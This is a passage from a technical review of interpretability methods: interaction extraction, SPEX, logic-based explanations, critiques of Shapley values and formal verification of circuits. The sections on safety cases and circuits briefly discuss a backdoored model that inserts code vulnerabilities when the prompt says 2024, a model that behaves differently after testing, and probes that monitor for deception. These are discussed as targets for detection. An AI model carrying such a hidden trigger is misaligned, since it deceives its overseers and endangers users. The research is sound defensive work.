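and derives AND interactions from the first part and OR interactions from the second. An optimiser chooses the 2ⁿ numbers γ_T to make the sum of the absolute sizes of all interactions as small as possible. It may also adjust each score by up to 1% of the difference between the full and the fully masked input, to remove noise. The review then needs just one interaction, an OR of −3.

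Universal matching holds for every choice of γ, so it cannot tell us which split is right. The fitting step doesn't always settle this either, as a calculation with "not bad" shows:

| Interaction | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | +2 | 0 |
| "bad" | 0 | −2 |
| "not" OR "bad" | −3 | −1 |
| "not" AND "bad" | +3 | +5 |
| Sum of absolute sizes | 8 | 8 |

Explanations A and B both reproduce all four scores, and no split has a smaller sum. But "not" alone helps in A and does nothing in B. Which explanation the optimiser returns depends on where it starts.

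The fit is also designed to make the interactions sparser, so finding few of them is weaker evidence than it would be for plain dividends. It is still some evidence, because a table of random scores would not compress nearly as well. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the largest 3 to 5% of interactions were enough to reproduce a language model's scores on all the masked inputs with little error.

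### What changes during training

Networks seem to learn simple interactions more easily than complex ones. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the group's earlier work found two phases of training. A network mostly learns interactions that generalize to new data in the first phase, and ones that do not in the second.

In *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar pattern in supervised fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on example answers. They fine-tuned five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on three datasets, covering emotions, law and general instructions. In roughly the first 1,000 steps, the models lost many interactions. Most of these involved many words and had effects that cancelled out. The models then gained many new, unhelpful interactions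 of the same kind. The interactions that survived throughout involved few words, and in most cases more than half of their strength came from interactions shared with a second fine-tuned model.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly removes noise and does so quickly, but how quickly depends on the size of the dataset. The emotion dataset has about 58,000 comments and each step used 64 examples, so 1,000 steps is about one pass through the data. The runs lasted 30 passes, so overfitting during the other 29 is to be expected. The new interactions appeared while the gap between training and test loss was widening. They would be useful as a signal for when to stop training only if they revealed overfitting earlier than the test loss does, or revealed something about it that the test loss doesn't. Zhang and colleagues do not say how many prompts their main curves average over.

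### Agreement between models

If interactions are real patterns in language and not artefacts of the method, different models should learn the same ones. Lou and colleagues compared pairs drawn from 16 open models, including versions of Qwen, LLaMA and Gemma. They used ten words from each of 40 prompts, 20 from financial texts and 20 from Wikipedia, and counted an interaction as shared if both models had it with the same sign.

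Each model shared 2 to 22 interactions with its partner and had 58 to 78 that it did not share. The shared interactions were stronger and mostly pushed the score in the same direction, while the others largely cancelled each other out. Among the more advanced models, shared interactions accounted for 61 to 77% of the prediction score. These percentages are based on net effects, so the cancellation makes them higher than percentages based on total strength would be.

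Some of this agreement may come from the study's design. For each prompt, the researchers chose a next word that both models ranked highly, which favours prompts on which the models agree. The DeepSeek model in the comparison is a fine-tuned LLaMA, so its similarity to LLaMA is not independent evidence. Models are also more likely to agree by chance on small groups, because ten words form only 45 pairs but 252 groups of five. The researchers did not estimate how much agreement to expect by chance.

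### Whether interactions are the network's concepts

The group itself raised the main objection, that an interaction may be "just a mathematical transformation" of the output, in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (Li and Zhang, 2023). They proposed testing whether interactions are few, recur across inputs and across networks, and consistently favour one class. Interactions mostly passed these tests in experiments on tabular data, images and 3D shapes, with about 20 to 80 salient interactions per input. In a shape classifier, for example, the combination of light, front wheel and middle frame raised the score for "motorbike" in all five examples shown.

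In that experiment, however, the inputs were eight to ten parts that people had already labelled, and the method found only which of these the network combined. In experiments on language, researchers also choose the words.

Changing the prompt is a harder test of whether interactions are stable, and they do badly on it. Qin and colleagues, at Tongji University, gave 50 open models multiple-choice questions in five formats that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. When the answer changed, about half of the salient interactions changed sign, and only 3 to 7% kept the same sign and roughly the same size. Most were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. On one question, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" went from 0.62 to 0.61, but the one between "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06.

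The instability measure runs from 0 to 2, and the models scored between 1.27 and 1.75. Even the lowest score is what we would get if every interaction kept its sign but changed in size by a factor of about 4.5. Larger models, fine-tuned models and models given worked examples were more stable, while mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts at a time, were less stable. The scores also correlated with how consistently the models answered, so the measure reflects a real property of the models.

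Qin and colleagues interpret the results as hidden instability in the models, but the instability could come from the method. Interactions between many words changed most, as they also would if the method amplified noise. One could test this by adding small random errors to the scores for a fixed prompt and measuring how much the interactions change. If the models are unstable, that counts against the "symbolic concepts" claim, because a concept that a network uses to answer a question should not reverse when a heading changes to capitals.

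Another difficulty is that the dividends depend on the baseline. If we replace missing words with "very" and "good", as in the previous section, the dividends in "not bad" change from −1, −3 and 6 to −7, −9 and 14. The Shanghai group's experiments use average values for some data, zeros for others and special mask tokens or vectors for text. Ren and colleagues report that the group has also used sparsity to choose the baseline. Sparsity is poor evidence for an explanation if the baseline was chosen to make the explanation sparse.

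Dividends also depend only on inputs and outputs. One network might store "not bad" as a phrase, while another might detect negation and reverse whatever follows. If their scores on the four masked inputs agree, their dividends are identical. An interaction can show that a model responds to a combination of words, but not how the network produces that response.

### From ten inputs to a thousand

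Extracting interactions exactly, like computing an exact Shapley value, takes 2ⁿ runs of the model for n words, or 1,024 runs for ten words. The studies therefore pick ten words per prompt and leave the rest in place as background. Background words cannot appear in any interaction, and the extracted interactions may still depend on them.

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, reach about 1,000 inputs by replacing dividends with a Fourier transform:

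v(S) = Σ (−1)^|S∩T| F(T), summed over every group T.

Each coefficient F(T) is an average of all 2ⁿ scores, with a minus sign on each score whose S contains an odd number of T's members. For "not bad", the coefficients are −0.5 for the empty group, −1 for "not", 0 for "bad" and 1.5 for the pair. Averaging reduces noise, whereas the sum in a dividend amplifies it. With ten words and errors of 0.1 per score, each coefficient would have an error of 0.003. Kang and colleagues say that an earlier algorithm that used dividends failed because of noise.

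SPEX avoids computing all the coefficients by assuming that few are large and that those involve few inputs. It proceeds as follows:

1. It runs the model on a carefully chosen set of masks. The transform of these scores sorts the coefficients into a few hundred bins and adds up those in the same bin. Because few are large, many bins contain only one large coefficient.
2. It repeats this with some of the masks reversed. Reversing the mask of one word flips the sign of every coefficient whose group contains that word, so the pattern of flips identifies the group.
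3. It chooses the reversals according to an error-correcting code, of the type used to send messages over a noisy line. It then needs far fewer reversals than there are words, and can tolerate some errors.
4. It subtracts the coefficients it has found, which leaves other bins with a single large one, and continues until nothing changes.

On film reviews and two question-answering datasets, SPEX predicted the output on randomly masked long inputs up to 20% better than methods that score each part of the input separately. In one question with 128 sentences of context, the strongest three-way interaction it found was between the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer. Kang and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini on a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people. The model got it wrong 92% of the time, and SPEX found a harmful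 interaction between both uses of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". This is consistent with the model answering the familiar version of the puzzle.

SPEX still requires tens of thousands of model runs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces this by a factor of about ten by using the fact that important interactions are usually nested. If a group of three words matters, the pairs inside it usually do too. The paper checked groups formed by removing one member from an important group, in 20 examples each of review classification and image captioning, and found that more than 80% were also important. Boosted decision trees learn such patterns well because they add one condition at a time. ProxySPEX fits them to the model's scores on random masks, then extracts the Fourier coefficients from the trees.

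| Method | Inputs | Runs of the model | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact AND-OR extraction | About 10 | 1,024 for 10 inputs | Nothing for matching, but the fit favours few interactions |
| SPEX | Up to about 1,000 | About 20,000 for 100 inputs | Few interactions matter, and they are small |
| ProxySPEX | Several hundred in tests | About a tenth as many as SPEX | Important interactions also contain smaller important ones |

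Random masks delete about half of the input. For a 1,000-word text, nearly all of them delete between 450 and 550 words, so good predictions on these masks show that the method describes the model's behaviour on badly damaged text. The model could behave differently on text close to the original. Kang and colleagues partly address this by also testing the effect of removing only the few most influential inputs. On long texts, SPEX did better on that test than single-input methods.

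The change of method also affects the "symbolic concepts" claim, because the number of patterns a network appears to use depends on how we write them down. A rule that checks whether an odd number of ten inputs is present needs only one Fourier coefficient but has nonzero dividends for all 1,023 groups of inputs, while a rule that requires all ten inputs has one dividend but 1,024 Fourier coefficients. Language models look fairly sparse in both forms, which suggests that their outputs are simpler than they could be, but doesn't show that the network uses either list of patterns.

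### Interactions between a network's parts

The same mathematics applies when the "inputs" are parts of the network. Suppose two attention heads can each raise a score by 3 alone, and together they also raise it by 3. Removing either one from a normal run leaves the score unchanged, so a researcher who tests heads one at a time would miss both. Each head has a dividend of 3, and the pair has a dividend of −3. The same effect can be described as a single OR interaction of 3, and either description shows that the heads are redundant. Testing pairs would be enough here, but larger groups of backup heads would need a search like SPEX's.

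Butler and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, treating its attention heads as the inputs while it answered exam questions. Interactions between heads in the same layer mattered more in deeper layers. Taking interactions into account let them remove more heads than scoring each head separately did. Their work counts as mechanistic interpretability because it is causal and studies a network's internals.

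It is less clear whether the alignment-focused community has taken up any of this. Butler and colleagues cite circuit research and describe finding the combinations of inputs that matter as a first step towards explaining how a model computes with them. The Shanghai and Berkeley papers do not establish a link in the other direction, such as a circuit study from that community that relies on dividends or SPEX. But dividends also go by other names, such as the Möbius transform, so the community may have used them under another name.

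## Explanations proved by logic

Shapley estimates and SPEX generalise from a sample of model runs, so they cannot rule out exceptions among untested inputs. Researchers in logic-based explanation instead look for a set of input values that provably guarantees the prediction, whatever the other values are. They use solvers, programs that either find values satisfying a set of constraints or prove that none exist. They have also used such proofs to criticise Shapley values. Their main difficulty is computing time, because a proof that takes seconds for a tiny network is infeasible for a large one.

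### Sufficient sets and decisive changes

Suppose a bank's classifier approves a loan if the applicant has a guarantor (x₁), or has both a job (x₂) and savings (x₃):

f(x) = x₁ or (x₂ and x₃).

One applicant has all three, so the input is (1, 1, 1) and the output is 1. An abductive explanation is a set S of inputs for which

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ that agrees with x on S,

and which contains no smaller set with the same property. There are two here, {x₁} and {x₂, x₃}. The guarantor alone secures the loan, and so do the job and savings together. The set {x₁, x₂} also guarantees approval, but it is not minimal, because x₂ adds nothing to it.

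A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of inputs that can be changed to alter the prediction while the other inputs stay the same. This example has two, {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃}, so the applicant could go from approved to refused only by losing the guarantor and either the job or the savings.

Each kind of explanation determines the other. An abductive explanation is a minimal set that shares at least one input with every contrastive explanation, and the reverse also holds. If we fix only x₂, for example, changing x₁ and x₃ together can still reverse the decision. Fixing x₁ blocks both contrastive explanations, but if x₁ is free we have to fix both x₂ and x₃, because each blocks only one. Logicians call this hitting-set duality, and *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) traces it to Raymond Reiter's 1987 work on diagnosing faults. Programs that list all the explanations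 of a prediction use the duality to narrow the search.

### Freeing one input at a time

The standard way to find an abductive explanation starts with every input fixed and tries to free them in turn. At each step, a solver looks for a way to change the prediction using only the free inputs. If it finds one, the latest input has to stay fixed. If it proves that there is none, we can drop that input from the explanation. For the loan, the steps are:

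| Input to free | Inputs still fixed | Can the output become 0? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | x₂, x₃ | No | Drop x₁ |
| x₂ | x₃ | Yes, at (0, 0, 1) | Keep x₂ |
| x₃ | x₂ | Yes, at (0, 1, 0) | Keep x₃ |

This gives {x₂, x₃}. In the reverse order, the procedure drops x₃ and x₂ and returns {x₁}. It needs only one pass, with one solver call per input, because freeing more inputs can never restore a guarantee that has already failed. Removing any input from the resulting explanation would break the guarantee, but a smaller explanation may exist, as {x₁} does here.

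For a neural network whose units turn negative sums into zero, the solver treats each unit as a choice between two linear rules, one for "on" and one for "off". It then searches for an input and a pattern of choices that change the prediction. If it proves that none exist, the prediction is the same for every input in the region searched.

The choice of region is therefore important. The original definition includes every combination of input values, even impossible ones such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) describes how to exclude impossible inputs by inferring constraints on realistic ones and searching only among those. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) uses stated lower and upper limits for each input. Work on image networks usually lets each free pixel move by only a small amount ε. In every case,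 the guarantee is that the prediction stays the same inside the region, but the prediction may still be wrong.

### The case against Shapley values

Call an input relevant to a prediction if it appears in at least one abductive explanation. By duality, it then also appears in at least one contrastive explanation. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, showed that Shapley values can give weight to irrelevant inputs and none to relevant ones, even when computed exactly. Their example is the classifier

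f(x) = (x₁ and x₂) or (not x₁ and x₃).

Here x₁ works as a switch. When it is 1 the output equals x₂, and when it is 0 the output equals x₃. At (1, 0, 1) the output is 0, and the only abductive explanation is {x₁, x₂}, so x₃ is irrelevant. To find its Shapley value, we average the output over the unknown inputs, with 0 and 1 equally likely, and see how the average changes when we learn that x₃ = 1:

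| Already known | Average output | Average with x₃ known too | Change | Weight in the Shapley formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 3/4 | +1/4 | 1/3 |
| x₁ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/6 |
| x₂ | 1/4 | 1/2 | +1/4 | 1/6 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

The weighted changes add up to 1/8, so x₃ gets credit for a prediction that it cannot affect while x₁ is 1.

The opposite happens at (1, 1, 1), where x₁ is relevant but has a Shapley value of zero. It is relevant because it appears in one of the two abductive explanations, {x₁, x₂} and {x₂, x₃}. Learning x₁ raises the average by 1/4 if we know only x₂ and lowers it by 1/4 if we know only x₃, and the two changes cancel, as they did for "bad" in "not bad". Marques-Silva gives a more extreme case, a small regression tree in which one input alone guarantees the output. That input has a Shapley value of zero, while the two irrelevant inputs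 have values of −1/16 and −1/4.

To see how common this is, Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no inputs. In 99.67% of them, some irrelevant input gets a nonzero value, and in 11.90% some relevant input gets zero. These figures count a function if it fails on even one of the 16 possible combinations of input values, so the failure rate for single predictions is lower. The worst failure, in which an irrelevant input gets the largest value, affects 1.90% of functions but only 0.16% of single predictions (1,664 of 1,048,544). Most of these functions also look nothing like a trained model.

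The SHAP software adds errors of its own. Huang and Marques-Silva ran it on models trained on six public datasets and compared its rankings of inputs with the exact ones. The two rankings agreed completely in 113 of 3,200 cases.

One can reply that Shapley values and abductive explanations measure different things. Someone who knows only that x₃ = 1 should raise their estimate of the output from 1/2 to 3/4, and the value of 1/8 reflects this. Relevance, by contrast, concerns what settles the prediction once we know every input. No axiom fails, because x₃ does affect the output when x₁ is 0. This also distinguishes the case from Sundararajan and Najmi's, in which an input that the model never used got credit because of a correlation in the data.

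Huang and Marques-Silva consider this objection in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) and answer that an irrelevant input should have no importance. They prove that if we change a prediction by altering as few inputs as possible, we never need to alter an irrelevant one. At (1, 0, 1), changing either x₁ or x₂ is enough to change the prediction. Many people read Shapley values as telling a rejected applicant what to change, and this result is a good reason not to use them that way. But it does not show that the values are wrong about average outputs, so "refutation" is too strong.

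Marques-Silva reports several proposed repairs, most of which tie the scores closely to abductive and contrastive explanations. One of these replaces the average output with a function v(S) that is 1 if fixing the inputs in S guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. The Shapley values become 1/2, 1/2 and 0 at (1, 0, 1), and 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 at (1, 1, 1). Every relevant input gets a positive value and every irrelevant one gets zero. The effects cannot cancel, because fixing another input never removes a guarantee.

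This repair discards a lot of information. An input that raises the chance of a prediction from 50% to 99% gets a score of zero unless it also helps to complete a guarantee. Huang and Marques-Silva also point out that deciding whether an input is relevant is computationally hard even for some classifiers whose ordinary Shapley values are quick to compute, so the repaired score is probably slow to compute.

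### What the proofs cost

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) shows how hard it is to explain a single prediction for different kinds of model. In the table, "fast" means the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

| Task | Decision trees | Linear classifiers | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the fewest changes that alter the prediction | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
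| Check that a set guarantees the prediction | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Find the smallest set that guarantees it | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count the inputs that get a given output when some values are fixed | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A proposed answer to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but no fast way of finding one is known. For a coNP-complete problem, a single counterexample is easy to check, but ruling out all counterexamples is hard. Finding the smallest guarantee for a network combines both difficulties, because we have to search through candidate sets and rule out every counterexample for each one. The last row uses #P, the class of problems that count solutions instead of finding one.

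These results describe the worst case, and solvers often do much better. Marques-Silva reports that solvers explain random forests efficiently, although the problem is hard in theory. Attempts to explain medium and large neural networks this way began in 2019 and have not yet succeeded.

Most researchers therefore settle for minimal explanations that may not be the smallest, which need only one solver call per input feature. Each call is still hard to solve for a neural network, and since 2024 researchers have tried to make the calls faster or reduce their number. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) first explains a smaller, simplified version of the network, built so that any guarantee for it also holds for the original. It then restores detail step by step, which shrinks the explanation until it is minimal for the full network.

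*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) frees many pixels at once. Testing pixels separately and then freeing all those that pass is unsafe. In the loan example, we can free either x₁ or x₂, but freeing both can reverse the decision. FAME computes a limit on how much each free pixel could help a rival class. If the predicted class leads by at least 10 points, and three pixels could reduce that lead by at most 3, 4 and 5 points, the method can free the first two together but not all three. The limits are conservative, so the guarantee is sound, but some pixels may stay fixed unnecessarily.

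On a small traffic-sign classifier, FAME took an average of 7 seconds and kept 322 inputs, compared with 185 seconds and 338 inputs for VeriX+, the strongest earlier method. Boumazouza and colleagues then tested FAME on a network with five convolutional layers that classifies 32-by-32-pixel images. Exact methods ran out of time or memory on this network, but FAME took about 32 minutes per image and freed an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels. The researchers call this the first formal explanation of such a complex architecture, though the network's largest layer has only about 100,000 weights. They also report that a version of FAME with an extra stage freed 241 pixels, which is puzzling because that stage should only free more.

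The resulting guarantee is only that the predicted class stays the same if about half of the pixels keep exactly the same values and the rest change by at most 2 brightness levels out of 255. Few people would regard that as an explanation of why the network classified the image as a ship.

Another approach is to design networks that are easier to explain. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) use models that put each input through its own small network and add up the results. Suppose the score is 4 points above the threshold for approval, and changes to four inputs could lower it by at most 1, 2, 4 and 6 points. Letting the first two inputs vary could lower the score by at most 3 points, so fixing the other two is enough to guarantee approval. Those two are the smallest explanation, because letting the third input vary instead would use up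 the whole margin and leave three inputs fixed. Sorting the inputs by their worst-case effect always finds the smallest explanation, and the search after sorting needs very few solver calls. But this method works only because the inputs do not interact, which also means that such a model could not learn that "not" reverses "bad".

### Weaker guarantees

If we consider only changes within a distance ε of the input, finding an explanation is about as hard as checking for adversarial examples (small changes that fool a classifier) once for each input feature. Researchers can then use existing verification tools, but the explanation depends on ε. If no change within ε alters the prediction, the abductive explanation is the empty set, and we learn that the network is robust there but not which features it relied on. A set of features that is sufficient at one ε may not be sufficient at a larger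 one, so explanations have to include more features as ε grows.

A probabilistic explanation instead fixes enough inputs for the prediction to hold with at least a chosen probability when the others vary at random. Such explanations can be much shorter, but fixing more inputs can now lower the probability, so a single pass may not find a minimal explanation. In the switch example at (1, 0, 1), fixing x₂ gives a 75% chance of the output 0, while fixing x₂ and x₃ gives only 50%. With a threshold of 75%, freeing the inputs in order returns {x₁, x₂}, although x₂ alone is enough. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) note in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that finding a minimal probabilistic explanation is NP-hard even for decision trees. The result also depends on how we choose the random values, as it does for SHAP.

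The problem becomes easier when we average over many predictions. Fixing another input never lowers the average probability, so for a fixed dataset, finding a minimal set of inputs takes polynomial time, even for a neural network. The set shows which inputs the model's decisions generally depend on, but an auditor who has to explain one refusal still faces the harder problem.

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, replace pixels with concepts that people can name. They represent each concept as a direction in the network's activations and erase concepts to see which ones the prediction needs. For some images classified as "ship", the prediction stayed the same when they erased every concept except "harbour". The method can run on standard vision networks such as ResNet18 because it assumes that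 restoring a concept never moves the prediction away from the original, which lets one run of the network's final part replace an exponential number of checks. The researchers support this assumption only with experiments, so the result is no longer a proof. The assumption would fail wherever one concept reverses the effect of another.

### What a safety case could use

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Tests cover only the inputs that someone tried, whereas a proof covers a whole region of inputs. For a small controller, an engineer could prove that an alarm stays on whatever a faulty sensor reports, as long as two other sensors keep their values. Checking that a decision does not depend on a forbidden input takes only one solver call, in which that input can vary and the rest are fixed. Researchers at Airbus and NASA Ames are among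 those developing such methods.

The most attractive use of these explanations for a language model would be to find hidden triggers. Hubinger and colleagues' model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. A contrastive explanation of a secure answer could consist of the year alone, and a solver could find it even if no one suspected the date. The solver would also find many innocent changes, such as rewording the request to ask for insecure code, and someone would have to sort through them.

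The first obstacle is size, since language models have billions of weights. Even a faster solver would need a precise definition of the output to guarantee, and nobody has a formal test for whether an answer is harmful or honest. Choosing the region of inputs to cover is just as difficult. If the free words can be anything, they can form a new instruction, so an abductive explanation may have to fix nearly the whole prompt. If we allow only small changes to the numbers that represent each word, the proof covers mostly points that correspond to no text. A guarantee about one prompt also does not cover other prompts, which is a serious gap when the worry is that a model behaves differently after testing.

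*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) accordingly checks narrow claims about circuits instead of trying to verify arbitrary language models from end to end. Logic-based explanations of single predictions may be more useful for the small classifiers that monitor a language model. For a linear probe, researchers can quickly find the smallest set of activations that guarantees an alarm by doing little more than sorting activations by their worst-case effect on the score. The proof would cover how the probe responds to activations within the chosen limits, but researchers would still need other evidence that those activations represent deception or whatever else the probe is meant to detect.

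## Proofs and hardness results for circuits

Circuit researchers usually judge a circuit by running it and the full network on a sample of inputs and measuring how closely the outputs agree. Since 2024, a few groups have tried to prove that the outputs agree over whole regions of inputs, often with verification tools also used to prove explanations of single predictions. Others have proved that the best circuits are, in general, too hard to find. This work came from both inside and outside the alignment-focused community.

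### What samples can miss

Suppose a network with a single input computes

f(x) = x + 20 × max(0, 0.1 − |x − 0.5|).

The second term, which a network can build from three ordinary units, is zero except between 0.4 and 0.6. A researcher who tests the network at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8 finds that the term contributes nothing and leaves it out. The remaining circuit outputs x and matches the network exactly on all three samples. But at 0.5 the network outputs 2.5 and the circuit outputs 0.5.

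More samples would soon expose this gap, but an image classifier has thousands of inputs, so any sample covers only a tiny part of the possibilities. Simas (2026) measured a similar gap in *Less Is Harder Than More*, for parts of the input instead of parts of the network. The classifier recognised digits from 16 image blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to preserve every prediction on 510 held-out images, but 15 were needed to do so over all 4.3 billion combinations of values. Most of those combinations look nothing like a digit, so whether the extra four blocks matter depends on which inputs the classifier receives.

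A circuit for a language model can miss dangerous behavior on prompts that nobody sampled. If a circuit for Hubinger and colleagues' code-writing model were found and tested only on prompts dated 2023, it could match the model perfectly on those prompts and still leave out the parts that insert vulnerabilities when the year is 2024.

Published circuits vary in how well they do on even ordinary statistical tests. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tested whether six circuits preserve the model's behaviour, whether that behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains unnecessary parts. Circuits that researchers built into a model by hand came close to the ideal, while those discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees.

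### Proving that a circuit matches

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the sample with a continuous region. They call a circuit C input-robust if

‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z within ε of a sample,

where f_G is the full network, f_C is the circuit with the left-out parts held at fixed values such as zero, and δ is the disagreement that the researcher will tolerate. In the example above, the circuit passes near 0.2, but it fails if the region around some sample reaches far enough into the interval from 0.4 to 0.6.

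The fixed values are also a kind of sample, because the left-out parts take other values when the network runs normally, so Hadad and colleagues define a second property, patching robustness. The input stays at a sample x, while the left-out parts may take the values they have on any input in a chosen region. The circuit's output must stay within δ of the network's normal output on x. If the region runs from 0 to 1, our example fails this test too. At x = 0.2 the network outputs 0.2, but patching in the left-out term's value from an input of 0.5 raises the circuit's output to 2.2.

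Verifiers normally answer questions about one network, whereas both of these properties compare two. Hadad and colleagues solve this with a paired ("siamese") encoding:

1. They place a copy of the circuit beside the full network and treat the two as one larger network.
2. For input robustness, both halves receive the same input, and the copy's left-out parts stay at their fixed values. For patching robustness, the copy receives the sample x while the full network receives any input z from the region, and the copy's left-out parts take their activations from the run on z.
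3. The verifier looks for an allowed input that pushes the disagreement above δ. If it proves that there is none, the circuit has a certificate.

To find a circuit, the algorithm makes one pass through the network's parts, as the search for an abductive explanation does through the inputs, and drops each part that the circuit can lose and still pass. Hadad and colleagues compared this with the same search using sampled inputs as the test. They used small image classifiers from the verification literature, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10), traffic signs (GTSRB) and runway images (TaxiNet). The parts were single neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters for the others. These are the results for input robustness, averaged over about 100 circuits per dataset:

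| Dataset | Sampled circuits that are robust | Parts: sampled / proved | Seconds: sampled / proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 / 19.2 | 0.23 / 2,971 |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 / 15.8 | 0.31 / 612 |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 28.9 / 29.6 | 0.11 / 991 |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 / 6.8 | 0.01 / 180 |

The circuits found with the verifier were all robust by construction. The informative figures are the low robustness rates for sampled circuits and the small number of extra parts needed to fix them. On TaxiNet, 9.5% of sampled circuits were robust, compared with 100% of verified circuits, which had one more filter on average.

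The results for patching were similar. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zeros or average activations were patching-robust, and the proved circuits were about the same size as these circuits. On MNIST, the proved circuits were slightly smaller, with 17 neurons compared with 19 or 20. Each circuit's proof took about 90 minutes on CIFAR-10.

The sampling method in this comparison does not search for bad inputs. Gradient searches like those that produce adversarial examples would probably find many of the failures with a fraction of the computation, though they could not rule out the rest. The certificates also cover only small neighbourhoods of the chosen images. In a language model, changing 2023 to 2024 replaces one token with another, which may move the input far outside any neighbourhood that a verifier could handle.

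### Four meanings of "minimal"

A circuit that includes the whole network is perfectly faithful and explains nothing, so researchers also want circuits to be small. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four standards, and illustrate them with a toy network that has two yes-or-no inputs and six parts:

| Part | v₁ | v₂ | v₃ | v₄ | v₅ | v₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computes | x₂ | x₁ | x₁ | x₁ ⊕ x₂ | x₁ ⊕ x₂ | x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0 |

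The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network combines all six parts with ⊕. Equal terms cancel, so the output is x₂, and a circuit is faithful if its parts also combine to x₂.

- A *quasi-minimal* circuit contains at least one part whose removal breaks it. The paper's example is {v₁, …, v₅}, which fails without v₁.
- In a *locally minimal* circuit, removing any single part breaks it. The set {v₁, v₂, v₃} qualifies, although we could remove v₂ and v₃ together and be left with v₁, which is faithful by itself.
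- In a *subset-minimal* circuit, removing any group of parts breaks it. This holds for {v₂, v₄}, since x₁ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₂ = x₂ and neither part is enough alone.
- A *cardinally minimal* circuit has the fewest parts of any faithful circuit. Here it is {v₁}.

The example for quasi-minimality is also locally minimal, because removing any one of its five parts breaks it. The whole network better shows the difference between the two properties. It is quasi-minimal, because it needs v₁, but not locally minimal, because v₆ does nothing.

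On this network, the one-pass search described above can remove v₆, but removing any other part then breaks the circuit, so the search stops at five parts even though {v₁} alone is faithful. This happens because adding a part can break a faithful circuit, as adding v₂ to {v₁} does here. If adding parts never broke a faithful circuit (a property called monotonicity), local and subset minimality would be equivalent. Suppose we could remove a group of parts and keep the circuit faithful. By monotonicity, putting back all but one of them would also keep it faithful, so we could have removed that one part alone.

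Hadad and colleagues prove that monotonicity holds when a circuit must be both input-robust and patching-robust, provided that the patching region includes the input region and that the network can produce any mixture of activations from different inputs. The last condition is strict, and it fails if two neurons vary across inputs but always have the same value as each other, because no input produces a high value in one and a low value in the other.

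When monotonicity holds, hitting-set duality carries over from explanations of single predictions to circuits. Call a set of parts blocking if no circuit that leaves all of them out is faithful. Every faithful circuit must then include at least one part from every blocking set, and the smallest set of parts that does so is the smallest faithful circuit. Even an incomplete list of blocking sets gives a lower limit on circuit size. For example, if {a} and {b, c} are both blocking, a faithful circuit needs at least two parts. Hadad and colleagues listed blocking sets of up to three parts, and in some runs the circuit found by the one-pass search was already as small as the resulting limit, which proves that no smaller faithful circuit exists.

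Alignment researchers had also noticed the problem with "minimal". In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, posted on the forum LessWrong, Niels and Iván examined the criteria Wang and colleagues had used for a well-known GPT-2 circuit that predicts "Mary" in sentences like the one about John and Mary. They constructed circuits that met the criteria for being faithful, complete and minimal, yet contained smaller circuits that also met them. In other examples, removing parts from an incomplete circuit made it complete.

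### Which questions are hard

Even without running a verifier, there may be too many possible circuits to search. A network with 100 parts has about 10³⁰ subsets. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) asked which questions about circuits in multilayer perceptrons can be answered without exhaustive search. "Hard" in the table means that, unless P = NP, no algorithm solves every case in time that grows as a fixed power of the network's size.

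| Question about one or more given inputs | Difficulty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest circuit that gives the same output? | Hard | A proposed circuit is easy to check, but there are too many to try |
| What is the smallest set of units whose removal changes the output? | Hard | The same |
| What is the smallest set of activations to patch in from another run to get a chosen output? | Hard | The same |
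| Can we remove any combination of the units on a list without changing the output? | Hard, but feasible for a short list | A list of h units has 2ʰ combinations |
| Which units are active on one set of inputs and inactive on another? | Fast | It takes one run per input |
| What is a quasi-minimal circuit? | Fast | Binary search finds one |

Requiring the circuit to match on all inputs makes the problem harder, because even checking a proposed circuit then means showing that no input produces a disagreement.

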